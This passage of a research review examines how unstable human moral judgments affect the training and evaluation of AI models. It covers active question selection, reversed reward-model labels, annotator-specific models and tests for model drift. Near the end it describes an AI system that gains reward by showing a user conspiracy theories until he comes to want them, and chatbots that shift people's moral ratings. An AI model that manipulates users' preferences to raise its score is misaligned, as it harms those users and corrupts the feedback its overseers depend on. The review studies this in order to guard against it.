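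Keswani and colleagues also simulated participants who changed their view once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some simplified their standard to the feature that had mattered most to them, while others switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian rule recovered well, overtaking random questioning on average within 10 more questions after an early simplification and within 20 after a complete switch. With ten features, both rules often did no better than random questioning for the rest of the test, and sometimes worse, especially when the change came late.

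Active selection is vulnerable here because it uses earlier answers to choose later questions. After 30 answers, the program has a fairly precise estimate of the old weights and picks pairs that are close calls under them. Many of those pairs may be easy under the new weights and reveal little. The program also keeps fitting its model to the old answers, and well-chosen old answers probably keep the estimate closer to the old weights than random ones would. With more features, it has more weights to correct. Castro and Nowak note a similar problem: practical active methods often start well and then fall behind random selection because the first few labels sidetrack them.

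Smaller changes did less harm. Both rules recovered well when participants simplified to their four most important features instead of one. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving older answers less weight if a developer expects people's views to change over time. But if the answers vary only because of noise, giving older ones less weight throws away useful data.

The program assumed that people add up weighted features, but some simulated participants followed if-then rules, and others used facts that the program did not have. The benefit of active selection shrank as the mismatch grew, until active selection did about as well as random questions. A real participant might count dependents only when the patient is young, which a simple weighted sum can't represent.

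Simulations can show which kinds of instability would cause problems, but not how common each kind is. Keswani and colleagues call for experiments in which people answer both actively selected and randomly selected questions.

### Reversed labels on close pairs

Errors in labels could do more damage on some cases than on others. Wu tested this with reward models, which score a chatbot's responses so that developers can train it on human preferences. The models learned from 160,800 pairs of responses to give a higher score to the one a person had preferred, and Wu tested them on 8,552 new pairs. Wu added errors by swapping the labels on some training pairs, so that the rejected response counted as the preferred one.

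Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores changed 40% of the smaller model's rankings on the test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the widest score gaps changed 23%, and swapping a random 30% changed about 20%. Swapping half of all labels at random, which removes all the information in them, changed 44%. The larger model also lost nearly all its ability to tell preferred from rejected responses when Wu swapped the labels on the closest-scoring pairs.

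If contested moral cases are like the narrow pairs, label errors on them could be especially harmful. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, far more than ordinary instability would reverse. If contested cases made up 30% of the data, a rater with 86% stability on them would reverse about 4% of all labels. Even a rater who labeled every contested case at random would reverse only 15%. A model trained on fully reversed labels also learns the opposite pattern, whereas random reversals partly cancel out. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where errors do the most harm than of how much harm ordinary instability does.

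Wu suggests that the model learns disproportionately from close pairs. The training formula supports this for correct labels, because a pair whose scores differ by 3 pushes the model only about a tenth as hard as a tied pair. But if the label on that pair is swapped, it pushes the model nearly twice as hard as a tie would. From the formula alone, we would expect swapping labels on clear pairs to do more damage than swapping them on close pairs, so Wu's explanation seems incomplete.

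Wu's tests of random corruption also show how little a model's accuracy can reveal about bad labels. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

| Labels swapped at random | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Rankings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Many of the changes don't show up in accuracy because they cancel out. With 10% of labels swapped, about 6% of test pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these rankings might also have changed if Wu had retrained the model on the original labels. The test labels were also unreliable, since the annotators in Wu's choice-blindness experiment agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

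Other measures showed the damage more clearly. The average gap between the smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected responses fell by half when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels, and the larger model's gap fell by half at about 33%. The smaller model's scores also depended more on response length when 30% of labels were wrong, with the correlation rising from 0.16 to 0.29. A model trained on noisy moral verdicts might similarly rely on a superficial feature of the cases. A developer should therefore check whether new labels increase this reliance, as well as whether they reduce accuracy.

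### Models trained on unstable participants

In their 2025 kidney study, Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on 80% of each participant's answers and tested them on the other 20%. Answers and session-to-session models were both less stable for 153 people and both more stable for 147. With the study's main method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher on average for the less stable group.

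The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. The gap in error rates between the two groups narrowed to 5 points, but this model made more errors than the individual networks for every group, including the unstable participants.

Better training couldn't eliminate the whole gap, because the test answers came from the same unstable people. Suppose the steadier group departs from its usual answers 5% of the time and the other group 15%. A model that always predicted the usual answer would still have error rates of 5% and 15%, a gap of 10 points. A model that was wrong about a quarter of the usual answers would have error rates of 27.5% and 32.5%, a gap of only 5 points, because some of its mistakes would match people's departures. Noise in the test can therefore produce a smaller gap for a worse model, as in the pooled result.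 To measure how well a model had learned people's usual answers, a developer would need to test it against the majority of several repeated answers.

Keswani and colleagues also trained a network on each participant's answers from one session and tested it on later sessions. In three of the four sessions they tried, errors for the least stable group increased with the number of questions answered since training. The increase was smaller in the other groups. The rise in errors is further evidence that some participants' standards changed during the study.

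Giving recent answers more weight would probably help a model predict how these people would answer, but it would improve the model's verdicts only if the people's standards had improved.

### Choosing annotators as well as cases

Modelling each annotator separately can make better use of labels on contested cases. Wang and Plank (2023), in *ACTOR*, gave one language model a separate output for each annotator to predict whether that person would label a post as hate speech. They tested it on 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, all labelled by the same six people, and on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by at least three of 18 people.

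One of Wang and Plank's selection rules combined the model's outputs for all the annotators and chose the posts on which the combined prediction was most uncertain. Another chose the posts on which the predicted votes were most evenly split. Performance levelled off after about 30% of the available labels had been used. At that point, the model trained with the second rule had an F1 score of 52.3 out of 100 against the majority verdicts, compared with 55.8 after training on all the labels.

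Active selection probably did not account for most of that saving. On the Gab posts, no selection rule clearly improved predictions of the majority verdict over random selection. On the tweets, random selection led to slightly better estimates of how much people disagreed than the combined-uncertainty rule did. The separate outputs had a clearer benefit, tracking human disagreement much better than a single output for everyone. In preliminary tests, collecting every available annotator's label on each chosen post also generally worked better than spreading the same number of labels over more posts.

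Wang and Plank simulated the selection with stored labels, so no annotator could contradict an earlier answer. Their model, like other annotator-specific models, also depends on the same people remaining available.

Wang and Plank report that Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé's method, which takes predicted disagreement into account, did better than random selection. Gruber and colleagues describe another method, annotator-centric active learning, in which van der Meer and colleagues chose annotators so that their labels would represent a range of views. That could stop the most frequent raters from supplying most of the labels when the budget is small. But Gruber and colleagues warn that most current methods treat variation as either all noise or all genuine difference. Labels on a contested moral case are likely to contain both.

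The more recent *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) notes that labels are typically noisier for the cases a model is most uncertain about, and finds that assigning cases to suitable annotators can reduce wrong labels. Its method collects only one label per case, so no second answer can correct a poor assignment. It also needs correct answers to judge annotators against. For the evenly split kidney pair, choosing the "best" annotator could mean choosing the verdict.

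Asking several people seems safer than relying on one. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) compared selection methods using labels from real crowd workers. Methods that combined several people's labels tended to do better than methods that looked for the single best annotator. But extra labels could not correct mistakes that most workers shared. For example, nine of ten workers labelled one world news article as business, and the tenth chose sports.

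The researchers could identify that mistake because the article had a reference label, which contested moral cases lack.

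## Whether fresh labels can tell a model's improvement from drift

A developer can test a model on fresh labels kept out of its training data. But even a model that perfectly predicts people's usual answers will fail to match some labels on contested cases. How the developer picks cases can also change the score when neither the model nor the people have changed.

### The highest score a model can reach

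If a person gives their usual answer to a case with probability *s* (their response stability), two of their answers to it match with probability *s*² + (1 − *s*)². This is 98% when stability is 99%, and 76% when it is 86%, as in contested cases. About a quarter of fresh answers to contested cases will therefore differ from the stored ones even if nobody's opinion has changed.

A model that always gives the answer the rater gives most often to each contested case would match 86% of the rater's fresh answers. If the rater departs from that answer unpredictably, no model can do better in the long run. A developer who sees a score of 95% should therefore suspect that the test answers got into the training data or that the rater saw the model's verdicts. When the answers come from many people, a single verdict can match fewer of them, at most about 53% on the evenly split kidney pair.

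A developer who knows the raters' stability can work back from the observed score, *m*, to the share of dominant answers that the model gets right:

share right = (*m* − (1 − *s*)) / (2*s* − 1)

A model that matches 80% of contested answers from raters with 86% stability gets about 92% of their dominant answers right.

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses similar algebra to correct whole datasets for inconsistent raters. If people contradict themselves on a share *r* of repeated questions, the chance that any one answer differs from that person's usual answer is (1 − √(1 − 2*r*))/2. In a large collection of online comments, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments that about 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic. That implies a 17.6% chance that an answer differs from the person's usual one, and the correction turns a 60–40 split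 of raw answers into a 65–35 split of usual answers.

Models had seemed to do very well on these comments. The best had a ROC AUC of 0.95, meaning it ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 95% of the time. Gordon and colleagues then scored an imaginary model that always gave the majority verdict, and it reached only 0.73, even when they counted each person's usual answer as the correct one for that person. Without this correction for people's inconsistency, it would have reached 0.70, so lasting disagreement between people accounted for most of the shortfall.

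The correction is only partial. Some annotators had labelled the same comment three or more times, so the researchers could see their usual answers directly. On those comments, the correction closed about 27% of the gap between accuracy measured on single labels and accuracy measured on usual answers. One weakness is that it treats people as equally inconsistent on similar cases. If half the raters never departed from their usual answer and the other half did so 28% of the time, the true average rate would be 14%, but the formula would give 11%.

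### Why re-asked cases seem to side with the model

In the pool of 1,000 cases, the stored label differed from the model's answer on 23, even though the model always gave the rater's usual answer. If the developer asked the rater about these 23 cases again, about 21 of the fresh answers, or 91%, would match the model's.

The developer picked cases on which the rater had probably departed from their usual answer, and the rater rarely does so twice in a row. The rater would therefore seem to have come to agree with the model, even though they hadn't changed their mind. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it also exaggerated the benefit of re-rating the most disputed Estonian texts.

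Now suppose the model drifts and reverses its verdict on 20 of the 100 contested cases, against the rater's usual answer and for no good reason. The same rule picks about 37 cases.

| Cases in the pool | Picked | Fresh answers for the model | Fresh answers against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 settled | 9.0 | 8.9 | 0.1 |
| 80 contested, verdict unchanged | 11.2 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| 20 contested, verdict reversed | 17.2 | 2.4 | 14.8 |
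| Total | 37.4 | 20.9 | 16.5 |

Fresh answers side with the model on 56% of the picked cases. This is a clear warning, because the expected figure without drift is 91%. With 37 cases, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A developer who didn't have the 91% figure for comparison might be reassured, since every stored label had opposed the model and most fresh ones support it.

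About 21 fresh answers agree with the model with or without drift. Drift raises the number that disagree from 2 to 16, so the developer can count the cases on which the old and new answers both disagree with the model. Without drift, there would be six or more such cases only about 2% of the time. If the developer treated six or more as a sign of drift, the test would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting a model that had reversed just six contested verdicts.

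But that threshold depends on how stable the rater is. If the rater gave their usual answer to contested cases only 75% of the time, they would disagree with the model twice on about six cases even without drift. The developer therefore has to measure the rater's stability instead of borrowing a figure from the kidney studies.

### What to compare the picked cases with

The developer can measure how often raters contradict themselves by repeating old cases, chosen without looking at the model's verdicts. Repeats of settled cases would not help much, but a hundred repeats of contested cases, mixed in with other cases as Boerstler and colleagues did, would estimate a stability of 86% with a standard error of about 3 points.

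A random sample of the pool shows how often the model agrees with people overall, without the distortion from picking conflicts. It can also find errors that the conflict rule misses. In the example, about three of the 20 reversed verdicts match an unusual stored label, so the rule never picks them. However, the 20 reversals lower overall agreement only from 97.7% to 96.3%, and the developer would need about 1,000 fresh answers from a random sample to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

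The developer should also re-ask cases where the model's verdict did not change. If agreement falls by 30 points on the changed cases and by 10 points on similar unchanged ones, then a new panel, new wording or a real shift in opinion probably explains about 10 of the 30. The unchanged cases need to be about as contested as the changed ones, or the comparison will mostly reflect that people are steadier on easy cases. Raters should see all the cases mixed together, with the same safeguards on wording and order.

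A developer with two stored answers to each case can also avoid regression to the mean by using one to pick the conflicts and the other to measure agreement before the revision. In the example without drift, agreement on the picked cases would then be 91% both before and after.

Another way is to pick cases where the model's verdict changed between versions, regardless of their stored labels. For the 20 reversals in the example, fresh answers would agree with the new version on about 3 cases. If the revision had instead corrected 20 verdicts, they would match it on about 17. A mixture of 12 corrections and 8 harmful reversals would be harder to judge, because fresh answers would agree with the new version 57% of the time, and one answer per case could not reliably show which changes to undo.

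### More cases or more raters

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, recommend collecting one label per case. They prove that, with a large enough budget, this gives the best chance of finding the more accurate of two models that answer yes-or-no questions. The proof assumes that each case has a correct verdict and that any one label is more likely to be right than wrong.

They compare two ways of using three times as many labels. Asking three people about each case makes the labels more accurate, which widens the expected gap between the models' scores by a factor of at most 1.5, or 1.24 if individual labels are right 86% of the time. Labelling three times as many cases instead shrinks the random error in the gap by a factor of √3 (about 1.73), which helps more.

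A developer comparing a model before and after a revision learns only from the cases where the verdict changed, because cases on which both versions agree cannot affect the comparison. A random sample of 300 from the pool would include about six of the 20 reversals, so it is far better to ask raters about all 20 directly. Dorner and Hardt note that their result can fail when new cases are expensive, and here there are no more changed cases to add once all 20 have a label. The remaining budget is then better spent on more raters for the same 20 cases.

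A developer also needs more raters to test whether the model predicts the spread of opinion. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated one model that answered just as people did and another whose answers contained added noise. They measured how many human labels a test needed to tell the two apart. On all five datasets, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough by at least one measure of performance, almost always with more than 10 raters per case.

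*Building better AI benchmarks*, by two of the researchers (Korn and Welty, 2026), turns this into a rule of thumb. A developer should add more cases when checking a model against majority verdicts and more raters when checking it against the range of opinion.

The rule has exceptions. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found that one rater per item worked best for majority verdicts on toxic comments. On conversations that people had rated for safety, the adequate test of majority verdicts that needed the fewest labels used 5,000, with 40 raters per conversation. In these simulations, each model also gives as many answers per case as there are raters, so some of the benefit of a large panel may come from collecting more model answers, which requires no additional human labels.

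The 2026 study also corrects the earlier study's assumption that every answer came from a different person. In practice, each rater judges many cases, and a strict rater will be strict on all of them. When Pandita and colleagues accounted for this for comments that the same people had judged in batches of 20, the number of labels needed to compare the models on majority verdicts rose from 500 to 2,500. A developer who relies on a few regular raters, as annotator-specific models require, will have less evidence than the same number of labels from different people would provide.

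With 300 fresh answers, the developer in the example could ask five people about each of the 20 changed cases and five about each of 20 equally contested unchanged ones, leaving 100 answers for a random sample. If the raters had judged the unchanged cases before, their new answers would also measure how stable their judgments are. Five answers per case are too few to estimate how people split on it, but they should be enough to show which way most of the harmful reversals went if the raters broadly agree. They would show very little about a pair that splits people 53–47.

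### When people's answers move

Suppose two comparable panels of 100 people answer the same question two years apart, and support for patient A rises from 53% to 70%. The standard error of the change is about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Comparison with the new labels would make a model that kept its original prediction look as if it had drifted, and would fail to show the change in a model that had moved with the public.

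Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should follow legitimate changes in people's moral views, such as those from reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or inattention.

| Why the answers changed | Which answers the model should follow |
|---|---|
| People worked out their view through practice | The later ones |
| People got tired and ignored some features | The earlier ones, from when they considered every feature |
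| People have not formed a view yet | Future ones, after they have judged more cases |
| People weigh many features afresh each time | The current ones, while the developer points out inconsistencies |
| People answered at random | No particular session, using a training method that tolerates noise |

Choices alone seldom show which row applies to a given person, but some explanations are easier to rule out for a group. Random answers would push support towards 50%, so they cannot explain a rise from 53% to 70%. If the raters had come to care more about dependents, support for patients with dependents should also have risen in other pairs, including ones the raters had never seen, and the rise should still be present a few months later.

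A lasting and consistent change in people's answers could still be for the worse, since propaganda can produce one. Before calling the change moral learning, the developer has to look at people's reasons. If support for giving transplants to obese patients rose after doctors found that those transplants last longer than expected, the new answers rest on better information and the model should follow them. If the change comes from a moral argument and no new fact, someone has to judge whether the argument is sound, which can't be done by counting answers.

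Choosing between old and new answers is harder if the model can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first Bob dislikes this, and the system loses 100 points. But the exposure makes him a believer who values each further exposure at 100 points. If the system scores every step by what Bob wants at that step, its best policy over any period longer than two steps is to convert him.

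Scoring everything by Bob's initial wishes would protect him in this case. But if he had started as a believer, the same rule would make the system keep showing him conspiracy theories, and he might never get the chance to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. A developer who trains a model only on the original human answers risks the same problem, but continually training on the newest answers risks rewarding the model for influencing them.

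Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count when preferences change, and they find flaws in all eight. Some reward influence that people would not want, and others are so cautious that in many settings the system may do nothing. They also point out that the same numbers could describe a case where the influence seems good. If Bob's system were introducing him to exercise, many people would side with the later Bob. The pattern of preferences therefore cannot always be used to decide which ones should count, although the researchers note that people often manage to help one another acceptably without a general answer.

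### Whether the model has moved the people

Raters' answers stop being an independent test once the model has shaped them, and a short conversation may be enough to shape them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, and four others with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics.

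Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 straight after it and 6.8 when they returned. Low ratings, which only 26 of them had given, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the acts in the neutral conversations stayed at about 5.4. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants had not noticed the attempt to influence them.

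Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern, because the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, the directions they would tend to move anyway. The steady average in the neutral condition doesn't rule this out, because falling high ratings and rising low ratings would cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation. A cleaner test would randomize the direction of persuasion for each act.

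The model's verdict may influence people even without an argument. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which people got advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice affected their judgments whether or not it came with a reason. Raters who supply fresh labels therefore shouldn't see the model's verdicts or its arguments.

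*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people give others' advice only about 20% to 30% of the weight in their own judgments. That could still be enough to reverse a close call. Suppose someone's support for patient A is 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, and a chatbot's advice puts it at 20. If the advice gets 25% of the weight, their support falls to 46 and the verdict reverses. Someone who started at 90 would fall only to about 73 and still favor patient A.

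Even modest influence from the model could hide drift. If 30% of raters in the pool example adopted the model's verdict on each case and the rest answered as before, fresh answers would match the drifted model's on 69% of the picked cases, up from 56%. Re-asking cases where the model's verdict hasn't changed would not correct for this, because its influence there pushes people towards the answers they usually give anyway, while on the reversed cases it pushes them towards the drifted verdict.

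The developer has to compare people instead of cases. It could show the model's verdict to a random half of a separate group of raters to measure how strongly the verdict sways them, keeping the whole group's answers out of the anchor. Influence from outside the survey is harder to deal with. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, so many raters may already have discussed similar questions with a chatbot. The developer can ask raters how much they use the model and compare heavy users with those who never use it, but the two groups will also differ in other ways, such as age.

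Answers that people gave before the model's release can't have been influenced by it. A developer who sets some aside can check whether later answers have moved towards the model's verdicts, and whether they moved most on the cases where its verdicts changed. But the early answers also don't reflect anything people have learned since, so a difference between early and fresh answers could mean that the model has misled people or that it has given them a good argument.
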